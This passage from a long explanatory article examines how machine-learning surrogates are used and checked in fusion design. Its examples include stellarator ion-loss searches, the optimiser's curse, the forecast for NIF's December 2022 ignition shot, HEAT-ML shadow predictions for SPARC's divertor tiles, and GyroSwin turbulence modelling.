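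A larger test measures fast-ion confinement, which matters more directly to a power plant than quasisymmetry does. Each helium nucleus from the fusion reaction starts with 3.52 million electronvolts of energy, and the plasma relies on these fast ions to stay hot. Those that escape take their energy with them and damage the wall. Quasisymmetry is easier to compute than fast-ion confinement, but the two correlate only imperfectly, so Padidar, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative modeling for fusion*, simulated the ions directly. Their dataset, BoSS, covers about 180,000 equilibria, roughly a third of them with plasma pressure. For each equilibrium, they tracked 15,000 simulated ions for up to a tenth of a second, about the time an ion takes to slow down. An equilibrium counts as good if it loses no more than 10 per cent of its ions.

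The researchers trained surrogates on these results and had an optimiser adjust boundaries to reduce the predicted energy loss. They kept 206 designs, all with a predicted ion loss below 10 per cent. Full simulation confirmed that prediction for only 92 of the 206 (45 per cent), including 52.6 per cent of the 97 vacuum designs and 37.6 per cent of the 109 with pressure. The search was still worthwhile, since only about 11 per cent of randomly chosen test designs meet the limit at the same machine size and field strength.

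The same study includes a diffusion model, which generates designs to match requested properties rather than searching for a surrogate's best score. Of its designs, 43.6 per cent of those in vacuum and 60.9 per cent of those with pressure lost fewer than 10 per cent of their ions. These rates depend heavily on the requests, which the researchers had copied from real test designs already known to confine ions well, including the whole profile of the rotational transform. When they took requests from arbitrary test designs and changed only the loss figure, to 10 per cent, the success rate fell to 6.7 per cent, which is worse than picking test designs at random. The higher rates evidently came mostly from the other properties in the requests. The model would therefore be much less helpful to a user who wants low losses but has no well-confined design to copy from.

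### Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated

A surrogate's predictions can be correct on average and still be too high for the top-ranked design. A candidate's predicted score is its true merit plus the surrogate's error, so an error that raises the score improves its ranking as much as real merit does. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the optimiser's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in 2006.

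Suppose there are 1,000 candidates. Their true merits follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The surrogate's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the merits. The predicted score, the sum of the two, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winner's predicted score averages

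3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

Merit and error have identical distributions, so on average each contributes half of the winner's total. The winner's expected true merit is therefore about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error, even though the surrogate's errors average zero over all 1,000 candidates.

The size of the effect depends on how long the search is and how accurate the surrogate is:

| Candidates | Standard deviation of surrogate error | Winner's predicted score | Winner's expected true merit |
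|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

A longer search finds better designs, but their scores overstate their quality by more. Halving the scoring error makes the top-scoring design better and brings its score closer to its true quality.

Real searches can go worse than this example, in which the errors are equally large everywhere. A real surrogate's errors grow with distance from its training data, and an optimiser can search where they are largest. If huge errors are more common than huge merits, the design that wins a very long search gets its high score mostly from error, and its expected merit can fall back towards the average.

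For the same reason, a surrogate's published accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the winning design. Cadena and Merlo's surrogate had a typical error of 0.032 in the logarithmic score on 509,000 boundaries held out of training, but its average error on the designs that the optimiser found was more than ten times as large. The held-out boundaries also came from the same optimisation runs as the training data, and many were probably very similar to designs the surrogate was trained on.

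The same effect may appear between coarse and fine simulations in their gap-filling experiment. Of the 1,200 recomputed designs, which were sampled across the range of aspect ratios, 81.4 per cent met the strict limits. In a smaller test, the researchers recomputed only the 109 designs with the best trade-offs in the coarse calculation, and 61 of them (56 per cent) passed. The two groups differ in other ways, so selection may not fully explain the lower pass rate.

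### Remedies and their limits

The most effective remedy is to run the original simulation on a shortlist and report only that simulation's figures. In the worked example, if an exact simulation evaluates the 50 candidates with the highest predicted scores, the best of them has an expected true merit of about 3.2, almost equal to the 3.24 expected for the best of all 1,000. But no real simulation is exact. Choosing the best result from VMEC favours designs whose merit VMEC overestimates, for instance because their real fields would contain islands, and running VMEC again will not reveal the error.

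A designer can also scale down the winner's score. The right factor is the variance of true merit divided by the variance of the predicted scores, which is one half in the example. Calculating it requires knowing how large the errors are among the kind of designs the search selects. Data held out from training do not provide that information, as the 0.032 shows.

Averaging several surrogates reduces only the errors they do not share. In the example, averaging four surrogates with independent errors would halve the standard deviation of the error, as shown in the last row of the table. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the winner's score averages 4.1 and its true merit only 2.5. Surrogates trained on the same data are likely to share errors, and Cadena and Merlo found that theirs did. Averaging four of them reduced the scatter of errors on selected designs from 0.084 to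 0.072, but all four were slightly optimistic, so their average was too. Only 12 to 17 of the top 50 designs from each of the three replacement surrogates were also in the original surrogate's top 50.

Another remedy is to keep the search near known designs, though this limits novelty. When the optimiser varied CHORD's compressed numbers instead of the 81 coefficients, all 50 of its candidates were feasible. But the best of them scored −3.66, worse than the −3.89 obtained by looking up the best designs in the training data. The search is therefore useful mainly for finding alternatives to known designs.

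Safety margins help generated shapes meet the constraints. To measure their effect, Cadena and Merlo generated 10,000 shapes, each from a random starting point, and ran the 50 with the best predicted scores through VMEC. With no limits on the properties that the program could request, 3 of the 50 were feasible. Clamping the requests to the permitted range, with no margin, raised this to 4. A margin of 0.005 inside that range raised it to 22, and all 50 were feasible at every margin they tried from 0.010 to 0.025.

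All 47 failures in the run without limits had a slightly negative magnetic well. The search had pushed the designs right up to the constraint, so surrogate errors of only about 0.001 in the magnetic well were enough to cross it. The margin applies to what the program requests, so VMEC still has to confirm what the decoder produces. The same feedback procedure failed in one of the gaps between optimisation runs, where none of 180 candidates was feasible and changing the margins did not help.

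Finally, researchers can add training data where the surrogate is weakest. For BoSS, Padidar and colleagues wanted boundaries whose ion losses their surrogate would predict badly, but finding those directly would have required the computationally demanding simulation. Instead, they trained a second model to predict the aspect ratio, which can be calculated almost instantly from the boundary, and looked for shapes on which that model was wrong. Test designs with an aspect ratio error of at least 1 per cent were about 40 per cent more likely than random ones to have an above-average error in predicted losses. They added about 21,000 designs this way. Retraining on these can improve the surrogates, but the next search may find other designs that they predict badly, so researchers have to repeat the cycle of searching, simulating and retraining.

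### Measured fields and coil tolerances

All of these checks compare one calculation with another. Physicists can test a stellarator's field directly once its coils are built, before there is any plasma. At Wendelstein 7-X, they sent a thin beam of electrons along the field lines inside the vessel. The electrons made traces of gas glow along their path and lit up a fluorescent rod that swept through the beam. Long-exposure photographs of the rod showed the magnetic surfaces in cross-section, nested as the designers had calculated.

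The physicists also looked for small errors in the field. Certain magnetic islands can appear only if something, such as a misplaced coil, breaks the symmetry between the machine's five segments. They chose coil currents that would make the field very sensitive to one such error, then measured the width of the resulting island. In *Confirmation of the topology of the Wendelstein 7-X magnetic field to better than 1:100,000*, Pedersen, Otte, Lazerson and colleagues (2016) reported deviations smaller than one part in 100,000.

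This result shows that engineers can build a complicated optimised field very accurately. It also tests the assumption of nested surfaces, which VMEC cannot test. It does not show how the field behaves under plasma pressure or how fast turbulence carries heat out, which physicists studied in later experiments. The result applies to one shape, which came from conventional numerical optimisation, and none of the generated shapes in these papers has been built.

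The National Compact Stellarator Experiment (NCSX), at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, shows how expensive such accuracy can be. Its designers had optimised a compact quasisymmetric plasma, and the windings of its strongly bent coils had to sit within about 1.5 millimetres of their intended position. The laboratory made many of the main components, but the estimated cost kept rising and the completion date kept moving back, and the US Department of Energy cancelled the project in 2008. *Lessons Learned in Risk Management on NCSX* (Neilson, Gruber and colleagues, 2010) traced the project's risks mainly to the complex shapes and tight tolerances of the parts. The machine never ran, so its plasma design was never tested.

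None of the constraints in the CHORD experiments would have revealed this problem. The ConStellaration benchmark rewards fields that let the coils sit farther from the plasma, which makes them easier to build, but it does not measure how precisely engineers must place them. To find out, engineers would have to design coils for a generated boundary, shift each coil by a millimetre or two in simulation, and recompute the field and the ion losses.

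## The National Ignition Facility: a forecast tested by experiment

Testing a new laser-fusion design usually requires only a new fuel capsule, about 2 millimetres across, and time on an existing laser, whereas testing a new stellarator shape requires building a new machine. The largest such laser is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its 192 beams heat a metal can the size of a pencil eraser, called a hohlraum, which emits X-rays that heat the capsule. Physicists there can compare a forecast with a measurement within days. Some simulations have failed badly, but a machine-learning forecast has come true.

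### The failed predictions of 2009–2012

The simulations for NIF's first ignition campaign (2009 to 2012) predicted ignition, which NIF now defines as releasing more fusion energy than the laser delivers to the target. The capsules released far less. *Numerical Modeling of the Sensitivity of X-Ray Driven Implosions* (2012) reports yields about 3 to 10 times lower than those in detailed two-dimensional simulations, even though physicists ran these simulations after the shots and matched them to the measured shock timing, implosion speed and surface roughness.

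In a 2016 paper, Clark and colleagues reconstructed one shot from March 2012. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues on Livermore's machine-learning team reproduce the results in the slides for their talk *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2023).

| Simulation of the March 2012 shot | Neutrons (trillions) | Multiple of the measured yield |
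|---|---|---|
| Perfectly symmetric capsule | 33,000 | 79 |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3,900 | 9.3 |
| Supporting film only | 2,200 | 5.2 |
| All flaws, two dimensions | 1,100 | 2.6 |
| All flaws, three dimensions | 600 | 1.4 |
| Measured | 420 | 1 |

The measured neutrons correspond to about 1.2 kilojoules of fusion energy, roughly a thousandth of the energy the laser delivered. The worst single flaw was the "tent", a very thin plastic film holding the capsule in the middle of the hohlraum. In the simulation, it drove fingers of cold fuel deep into the hot centre. Surface roughness alone cut the yield fivefold. Together, the three flaws reduced the two-dimensional yield by a factor of 30, much less than the 600 given by multiplying their separate factors of 8, 15 and 5.

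The ranking of causes also differs from one design to the next. In a shot from September 2013, after designers had reshaped the laser pulse to make the implosion more stable, uneven X-rays reduced the fusion yield by a factor of 20, while the tent reduced it by a factor of only 5.

The measurements could also mislead. According to the 2012 paper, one kind of distortion in the hot fuel can look like another in X-ray images, so a team that corrects the distortion it sees may tune the implosion wrongly. In August 2022, McCall wrote in *Cloud and Microjet Mix* that nobody had yet explained the low yields in detail, and proposed that material thrown off the inside of the shell was another cause.

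### Correcting simulations with earlier shots

Designers have long adjusted their simulations to fit the data. In the simulations, neutron emission still peaks 400 to 700 trillionths of a second too early, according to *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (2025). Designers often correct the timing by setting the simulated laser power lower than what the real laser delivered.

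Such a correction can work well for the tested case but badly for others. The programmer who left out air resistance could make the ball land at the measured 80.26 metres by raising gravity from 9.81 to 31.1 metres per second squared. But at a launch speed of 10 metres per second, air resistance has little effect and a real ball travels about 9 metres, while the tuned program predicts 100 / 31.1, or 3.2 metres.

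The Livermore team's method corrects the simulation by adjusting its physical inputs. Spears, Brandon and colleagues published the forecast in *Science* in 2025, in a paper titled *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, and Kustowski and colleagues described the steps.

The team first ran about 30,000 simulations of an imploding capsule, varying eight inputs that are hard to measure directly, including the amount of shell material that mixes into the fuel, the unevenness of the X-rays at two moments, and the timing of the shocks. They then trained a neural network as a surrogate for the simulation, because the next step needs about a million evaluations.

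That step works backwards from real shots. In August 2021 NIF produced 1.35 megajoules (MJ), its record at the time, and repeat shots of the same design varied widely. For each shot, an algorithm tries many combinations of the eight inputs, uses the surrogate to predict the result of each, and gives more weight to those that match the measured yield, temperature, size, shape and timing. This method, Bayesian inference, gives a range of plausible explanations for each shot instead of a single one. Pooled over the original shot and its repeats, these ranges describe how much the flaws vary between shots.

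The team may have only two weeks to forecast a new design. It runs a few dozen simulations of that design at carefully chosen points and uses them to retrain the existing surrogate, a technique called transfer learning. It then draws many combinations of flaws from the pooled distribution and runs them through the retrained surrogate to get a probability distribution over the yield. The probability of ignition is the share of that distribution where the yield exceeds the laser energy.

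Fitting a curve to past yields would be simpler, but it could not predict how the same flaws affect a thicker capsule. The method is weaker when the simulation leaves out some physics, because the eight inputs shift to compensate, much as ignoring air resistance distorts an estimate of gravity from a falling object. The forecast then holds only if the missing physics has about the same effect in the new design.

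### The December 2022 shot and its two probabilities

Annie Kritcher's team at Livermore designed the December shot. A rise in laser energy from 1.9 to 2.05 MJ let them use a thicker capsule shell, which they chose using conventional simulations. They also adjusted the symmetry of the implosion. The machine-learning team then estimated the finished design's chance of success.

NIF fired the shot on 5 December 2022. The laser delivered 2.05 MJ and the capsule released 3.15 MJ, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* (2023). The target gain, which is the energy released divided by the energy delivered, was about 1.5. It doesn't count the far larger amount of electricity the laser consumed.

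Press coverage of the *Science* paper gave the forecast as a 74 per cent chance of ignition. The paper's abstract gives "greater than 70%" and says the prediction was made before the experiment. But according to Livermore's 2023 account, the team showed the laboratory's leaders a 50.2 per cent chance a few days before the shot, compared with 17.3 per cent for the August 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues give 48 and 7 per cent for the two designs. Kelli Humbird, a member of the team, told Gizmodo (*Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*) that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50 to 70 per cent.

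The 74 per cent figure therefore seems to come from a model that the team revised after learning the result. The revised physics may well be better, but only the figure of about 50 per cent was strictly a forecast.

### How much one success proves

One outcome says little about whether a probability was right. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability one forecaster gave to what happened by the probability a rival gave. Suppose the rival had simply said 50 per cent. Taking the 74 per cent at face value, the ratio is

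0.74 / 0.50 ≈ 1.5.

Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour the model by only 3 to 2. With the model's pre-shot figure of 50.2 per cent, the ratio is 0.502 / 0.50, so the success gives almost no reason to prefer the model to a coin toss. The success is stronger evidence against a sceptic who expected the new design to do no better than the old one. Using Livermore's 17.3 per cent for the old design, the ratio is 0.502 / 0.173, or about 2.9.

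Predicting the size of the yield is a slightly harder test than predicting whether ignition would occur. The team had projected two to three times the 2021 record, or roughly 2.7 to 4 MJ, and the measured 3.15 MJ lies within that range. Brian Spears, who leads the machine-learning work, recalled that the result fell towards the upper end of the range that the model gave a 50% chance of containing it. A result at the edge of that 50% range would be about 1.7 times as likely under the model's forecast as under a bell curve with the same centre but twice the spread. Humbird said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model".

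### Calibration over many shots

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 74 per cent chance happen about 74 per cent of the time. Checking this takes a series of forecasts, including the failures. Against a rival forecast of 50 per cent on every shot, each success multiplies the odds in the model's favour by 0.74 / 0.50, or 1.48, and each failure multiplies them by 0.26 / 0.50, or 0.52. If the true chance is 74 per cent on every shot, about 25 shots, with 18 or 19 successes, would bring the odds to roughly 20 to 1. Kustowski and colleagues count about ten full-scale NIF shots with deuterium-tritium fuel a year, while Humbird mentions a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year. A convincing test would therefore take between one and two and a half years, if the model stayed the same throughout.

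A forecaster can be calibrated by always quoting the average success rate, so a useful model must also give higher chances of success to the designs that will do better.

Little has been published about later forecasts. Kustowski and colleagues state that subsequent shots with the 2.05 MJ design "validated the predictions", and plot the yields against the region that should contain half of them. If the model is calibrated, about half the later shots should fall outside that region, and if nearly all fell inside, the predicted range was too wide.

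NIF had reached ignition eight times by late May 2025, according to *The Future of Ignition* (2025) in S&TR, Livermore's own magazine. This count leaves out the failed attempts and the probability the team gave each shot beforehand, so it can't show whether the team's forecasts were well calibrated.

The 2023 slides do contain testable forecasts, giving three untested designs an 83, 93 and 74 per cent chance of ignition. For the second, the model predicted that half of all shots would yield between 6.0 and 9.9 MJ. A forecast as confident as 93 per cent is easier to test, because a single failure would favour a 50 per cent forecast over it by 0.50 / 0.07, or about 7 to 1. However, all three designs assume 2.05 MJ of laser energy, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that it has temporarily lowered the laser's maximum from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ because debris was damaging the optics.

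### A changed design and a new one

The December design was similar to the one the model had learned from. The laser energy rose by 8 per cent, the shell became somewhat thicker, and the capsule was still diamond. This resembles the National Research Council's example of a bowling ball dropped from 60 metres after tests from heights of up to 50 metres. The success supports trusting forecasts for similarly small changes to tested designs.

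A new design is harder to forecast because the distribution of flaws still comes from the old shots. Retraining the surrogate only updates how the capsule responds to a given set of flaws. The reversal between the tent and the uneven X-rays shows that a change of laser pulse can alter which flaw matters most. A different shell material or pulse could also introduce a flaw that none of the eight inputs describes, and a few dozen extra simulations with the same physics would not reveal it.

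Small errors also matter more near ignition because the helium nuclei from the first reactions heat the surrounding fuel, which then reacts faster. A slight improvement in the capsule can therefore raise the yield several times over. Even for the first of the three untested designs, which the team treated as its new baseline, the central half of the forecast runs from 2.8 to 7.3 MJ.

### Has AI chosen a design at NIF?

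The largest improvement since 2022 that Livermore has described came from people working with conventional simulations. The diamond shell contains a little tungsten, which shields the fuel from the most penetrating X-rays. In older capsules the tungsten lay in a layer with sharp edges, and simulations showed that these edges caused shell material to mix into the fuel. The designers made the tungsten concentration rise and fall smoothly instead. S&TR reports that the next shot had a 30 per cent higher yield than the repeat of the December 2022 experiment. Two later experiments produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the nearest comparable shot with the old layer, and one reached 8.6 MJ, according to a Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026).

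Machine learning has begun to propose designs as well as judge them, but so far the results are only predictions. *Exploring scenarios for enhanced fuel compression and performance* used it to find a new sequence of three shocks that should compress the fuel much more. A Livermore project called ICECap searches for a high-yield capsule with an optimiser that combines simulations needing little computing power with others needing much more. *Inertial Confinement Fusion on El Capitan*, a conference abstract on the project, describes a design "to test on" NIF, so it had not yet been tested there.

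ICECap also scores each candidate under the flaws that the team inferred from past shots. This should weed out capsules that work only when everything goes perfectly, but it protects less against the optimiser's curse where the simulation itself overestimates the yield.

The University of Rochester has used machine learning to improve laser-fusion designs for its own, much smaller laser. Its researchers predicted the technique could produce 500 kilojoules at NIF's energy, Laser Focus World reports. That figure assumes the beams strike the capsule directly, whereas NIF's designers built it to heat a hohlraum.

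## Fast substitutes for plasma simulation in tokamak design

NIF's forecasters could correct their simulations with shots of a very similar capsule. Designers of a new tokamak have no shots from their own machine, so they rely on codes that physicists have tested elsewhere. Some of those codes take too long to run for every plasma and component they consider, so designers now use surrogate models instead. Much of this work concerns SPARC, a tokamak Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Devens, Massachusetts, and ARC, the power plant it wants to build next.

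### Magnetic shadows on divertor tiles

Much of the heat that leaks out of a tokamak plasma ends up in the divertor, an armoured part of the vessel where the outermost field lines meet metal tiles. The lines strike at a grazing angle, which spreads the heat over a large area. An edge that stuck up would face the heat directly, so engineers slope and bevel each tile to put the edge of the next in a magnetic shadow, an area hidden from the heat.

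A code called HEAT finds these shadows by following the field line from each point on a tile and checking whether it hits another component. If it does, the point is in shadow and HEAT assigns it no heat. Slides from 2024 by Corona, Churchill and colleagues, *Shadow Masks Predictions in SPARC Tokamak Plasma-Facing Components Using HEAT code*, describe a surrogate, HEAT-ML, that skips the tracing. The team took about 1,000 equilibria and a 15-tile section of SPARC's divertor, and covered the tiles with more than 70,000 points a millimetre apart. A small neural network then learned to label each point as shaded or exposed from four numbers: the plasma current, the safety factor near the edge (the inverse of the rotational transform), and the angles of the field at the top and bottom of the section.

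When the network provides the shadows, a HEAT run takes 90 seconds instead of 45 minutes. The network runs in milliseconds, and most of the 90 seconds goes to overhead and to reading and writing files.

The researchers measure accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a model that always gives the average. For the heat flux on the tiles, R² was 0.955 overall. It was above 0.75 in 178 of 186 cases and lower in the other eight, two of which the slides show, with values of 0.67 and 0.53. A later conference paper, *Generalizing Shadow Mask Predictions for SPARC Plasma-Facing Components Using Machine Learning*, gives a typical error of 0.45 megawatts per square metre for one equilibrium. But R² was 0.9992 in that case, the same value as for the best case in the slides. The two figures together imply that the heat flux varied from point to point by about

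0.45 / √(1 − 0.9992) ≈ 16 megawatts per square metre.

If it varied as much in the case with an R² of 0.53, the typical error there was about 11 megawatts per square metre (16 × √0.47).

HEAT-ML works only for the tile shapes in its training data. An engineer who changed a bevel would need a new database, and 1,000 HEAT runs at 45 minutes each take about a month in sequence. The current version is therefore better suited to planning plasmas for finished tiles than to designing new tiles. Corona and colleagues are trying to extend it to other shapes with graph networks, which take the layout of the parts as input.

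Other exhaust surrogates cover more than one geometry. In *Machine learning surrogates for multi-geometry EDGE2D-EIRENE studies of MAST Upgrade*, George (2026) trained networks on 23,379 simulations of a British tokamak in three divertor layouts. The networks predict twelve quantities, including the electron temperature at the tiles. George recommends them for comparisons within the range of conditions the simulations cover.

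### What a wrong shadow does to a tile

If the network marks a shaded area as exposed, operators may avoid a plasma that was safe. The opposite error can destroy a tile. In a conference abstract from May 2026, *Summary of Boundary Physics Work at CFS in Support of SPARC Operations*, Tom Looby of CFS expects up to 10 gigawatts per square metre to flow along SPARC's field lines if nothing is done to reduce it. Suppose the lines meet a tile at 2 degrees. Its face then receives

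10,000 × sin 2° ≈ 350 megawatts per square metre,

while an edge that faces the field lines receives all 10,000, about 29 times as much. The time a thick block takes to reach its melting point falls with the square of the heat flux, so the edge would start to melt roughly 800 times sooner than the face. Molten tungsten can also spray into the plasma and cool it, and the damaged edge casts different shadows in the next shot.

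CFS plans to prevent such heat loads by injecting neon, krypton or argon, which radiate most of the exhaust power away before it reaches the tiles. The margin for error may be small, because stationary magnetic disturbances that vary once around the ring make the heat load uneven. Scotto D'Abusco, Wingen and colleagues simulated these disturbances with HEAT in *Assessing plasma face component thermal response to rotating 3D magnetic fields* and found that the plasma had to radiate up to 95 per cent of the exhaust power to keep tile temperatures acceptable. At 90 per cent, twice as much heat would reach the tiles. HEAT-ML was trained on plasmas without such disturbances, and its developers list three-dimensional heat loads as future work.

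A high average score can hide a dangerous error. If 70 points out of 70,000 are wrong, the error rate is only 0.1 per cent, but if those points lie in a row one millimetre apart, they form a strip 7 centimetres long, enough to expose a whole edge. Operators can catch such errors in planned shots by running HEAT itself on the chosen plasma.

That does not test HEAT. Its heat loads come from empirical models fitted to other tokamaks, according to *3D PFC Power Exhaust Predictions for the SPARC Tokamak*, a conference abstract. Looby expects the exhaust to flow in a layer 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres wide. For a given power, halving the width doubles the peak heat flux, so this range alone makes the peak uncertain by a factor of two.

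The tiles may also not be exactly where the drawings show them. Magnets contract when they cool, the vessel expands when it heats up, and the attached parts move too. CFS simulates these movements as part of a digital twin, a computer model of the machine that its engineers intend to update with data from the real one. The company describes the project in *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion*. The twin combines the drawings of more than 2 million parts with conventional simulations and surrogates. CFS expects some of the surrogates to run millions of times faster than the simulations they approximate. Physicists in the control room will be able to compare the twin's predictions with measurements, but until SPARC runs, the twin can only represent the machine as designed.

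### GyroSwin and the cost of turbulence

Turbulence largely determines how hot the middle of a tokamak plasma gets. Gyrokinetic codes calculate it by tracking how particles are distributed across five variables, three for position and two for velocity. Designers more often use quasi-linear models, which calculate how fast each small wave would grow on its own and then estimate the combined heat flow with a formula fitted to full simulations. These models leave out zonal flows, which are bands of plasma that slide past one another and break up turbulent eddies.

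GyroSwin, a neural network with up to a billion parameters, learns the whole five-dimensional function instead. It predicts the next snapshot of the turbulence from the current one, then uses that prediction as the input for the following step. Paischer, Galletti and colleagues (2025), in *GyroSwin*, trained the network on simulations in which they varied four physical parameters: the safety factor, the rate at which the safety factor changes across the plasma, the temperature gradient and the density gradient. They kept eleven simulations for testing, six with parameters inside the region enclosed by the training data and five with parameters outside it.

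A model whose heat flux decayed to zero would have an error of about 120 in the paper's units. The table gives each model's error as a percentage of that figure.

| Model | Training simulations | Error inside the region | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-linear | 48 | 75% | 76% |
| Gaussian-process regression | 48 | 37% | 47% |
| GyroSwin | 48 | 39% | 47% |
| GyroSwin, small | 241 | 14% | 13% |
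| GyroSwin, large | 241 | 15% | 21% |

Gaussian-process regression, a standard statistical method, predicts the flux directly from the four parameters without modeling the turbulence. Trained on equal data, it did as well as GyroSwin. GyroSwin's error fell by more than half with five times the data, but the table doesn't include a regression trained on the larger set, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the network. The network does give physicists more to inspect. The large version reproduced the share of heat carried by eddies of each size almost perfectly, and it captured the zonal flows. Its average flux prediction was still slightly worse than the small version's, so simulating the turbulence realistically does not guarantee the best flux prediction.

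Paischer and colleagues report that GyroSwin runs about a thousand times faster than GKW, the code that produced its training data. But it needs a starting snapshot of developed turbulence, because the researchers discarded the first 80 of each simulation's 266 snapshots. If GKW must simulate that opening part for each new case, the whole calculation is only about three times faster. GyroSwin also accumulates errors because it uses its own output as input for later predictions. All its training simulations simplify the electrons in a way that leaves only turbulence driven by the ion temperature gradient.

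### Weak baselines

In a neighbouring field, speed claims like this one have often rested on unfair comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and claimed to beat a standard numerical method. Of these, 60 (79 per cent) had compared their model with a weak baseline, a conventional method that was slower than necessary for the accuracy in question. The review also found signs that researchers often leave negative results unpublished.

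Developers can easily create a weak baseline by accident. In a two-dimensional flow simulation, halving the grid spacing doubles the number of points in each direction and usually the number of time steps, so the calculation takes eight times as long. Suppose a network is as accurate as a coarse simulation, but its developers time it against one with a grid four times finer. The coarse simulation would also run 64 times faster than the fine one, so a factor of 64 in the network's measured speedup comes from the difference in grids rather than from machine learning.

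Johannes Brandstetter, who later co-wrote the GyroSwin paper, took up the subject in a two-page comment, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024). The GyroSwin comparison follows better practice in one respect, because it includes the simple regression that matched the network on equal data. Its speed comparison is less convincing because GKW solves the equations more accurately than GyroSwin does. A fairer comparison would use a coarser simulation with the same error as GyroSwin, or GX, a gyrokinetic code written for graphics processors like the one that ran GyroSwin. The review covered neither plasma turbulence nor later work, so its 79 per cent figure doesn't show how common the problem is among fusion surrogates now.

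### How a flux error changes the temperature

Designers want to know the plasma's temperature, but a turbulence model gives the heat flux for an assumed temperature profile. A transport solver therefore adjusts the profile until, at every radius, the heat flowing out equals the heating inside that radius. Integrated modelling may repeat the flux calculation thousands of times, so designers want fast surrogates for the turbulence model.

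The effect of a flux error depends on how abruptly turbulence sets in. In a simple model, the flux is zero until the relative temperature gradient g reaches a threshold g₀, and then rises steeply:

flux = C (g − g₀).

Suppose that in steady state the threshold accounts for 80 per cent of the gradient, and that the centre is five times as hot as the edge. If the surrogate overestimates the flux by 20 per cent everywhere, the solver reduces the part above the threshold from 20 to 16.7 per cent of the original gradient, so the total gradient falls by 3.3 per cent. Because g is a relative gradient, this reduction compounds from the edge inwards and makes the centre about 5 per cent cooler. Fusion power rises roughly with the square of temperature at fixed density, so the predicted power drops by about 10 per cent, half the size of the flux error.

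Two other kinds of error are worse. If the surrogate puts the threshold 10 per cent too low, the central temperature falls by 12 per cent and the fusion power by 23 per cent. If the edge temperature is 10 per cent too low, the solver lowers every value further in by the same proportion, and the fusion power falls by 19 per cent.

In a power plant, the plasma mostly heats itself, which amplifies the error again. Helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy and leave it in the plasma. If Q is the fusion power divided by the external heating power, these nuclei supply a share Q / (Q + 5) of the heating, or 91 per cent at a Q of 50. In the example with a 20 per cent flux error, lower fusion power reduces the heating and cools the plasma further, so the loss settles at about 17 per cent instead of 10. This estimate ignores radiation and the weakening of turbulence in a cooler plasma, which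 can offset part of the loss.

Density is harder to predict than temperature because turbulence can carry particles inwards as well as outwards. If 10 units flow out and 9 flow in, the net flow is 1. Overestimating the outward flow by 5 per cent raises the net flow to 1.5, an error of 50 per cent.

### Three discharges on Wendelstein 7-X

Physicists have tested this kind of calculation on the Wendelstein 7-X stellarator. In *Validation of a Comprehensive First-Principles-Based Framework*, Agapito Fernando, Bañón Navarro and colleagues (2025) used full gyrokinetic simulations instead of a surrogate, so their results concern the physics that surrogates approximate. Their calculation runs three codes in a loop. GENE computes the turbulence at eight radii, KNOSOS computes the losses that collisions and drifting orbits would cause without turbulence, and Tango adjusts the plasma profiles. In a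 demonstration that began with almost flat profiles, the loop took about 50 iterations to converge.

The researchers compared it with four cases from three discharges, two of them from different moments in the same discharge. Microwaves heated the plasma in two cases, and beams of neutral atoms supplied most or part of the heat in the other two. In every case the simulation covered only the inner 80 per cent of the radius, and measurements supplied the temperature and density at its outer boundary.

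With the density fixed at its measured values, the predicted temperatures generally stayed within the experimental error bars. When the solver also had to predict the density, it did satisfactorily for the two microwave cases, but both beam cases diverged from the data. The researchers then shifted the boundary values within their error bars, checking the agreement after each shift, until all four cases matched the data well. In the microwave cases, they also had to raise the assumed density of neutral gas at the edge tenfold before the particle balance settled properly. The final density profiles are therefore partly fitted to the data, like NIF's corrected simulations, and are weaker evidence than a forecast would be.

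The comparison of the turbulence itself is more independent, because the researchers checked it only after each stage and adjusted nothing to improve the match. The simulations correctly ranked the four cases by how readily turbulence carried heat. They were less accurate about the strength of the density fluctuations. The squared fluctuations differed between the two microwave cases by a factor of 10 in the measurements but only about 3 in the simulations. The turbulence may have moved out of the instrument's view, which the simulations could not have captured because each followed a narrow tube of field lines rather than a whole surface.

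The sensitivities agree with the simple model above. The researchers accepted flux differences of up to 20 per cent between coarse and fine simulations because such differences hardly change the temperature profile. But small changes to the profiles could reverse the direction of the particle flow, and small changes at the boundary shifted the whole core.

When the researchers left out turbulence at the scale of electron orbits in a microwave case, the predicted electron temperature deviated significantly from the measurements. GyroSwin's training data also leave out this turbulence. *Machine Learning for Electron-Scale Turbulence Modeling in W7-X* (2025) describes a learned model meant to supply it, refined and tested on simulations that the GENE-KNOSOS-Tango loop had already produced. Those simulations cover only the plasma states that Tango passed through on its way to a solution, and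 those states depended on its starting guess. A solver that takes another route may need predictions for conditions that the simulations didn't cover.

Three discharges on one machine are a modest basis for predicting how a reactor will behave. Agapito Fernando and colleagues plan to test higher-pressure plasmas and plasmas fuelled with frozen pellets, both outside the range covered so far.

### ARC's predicted power

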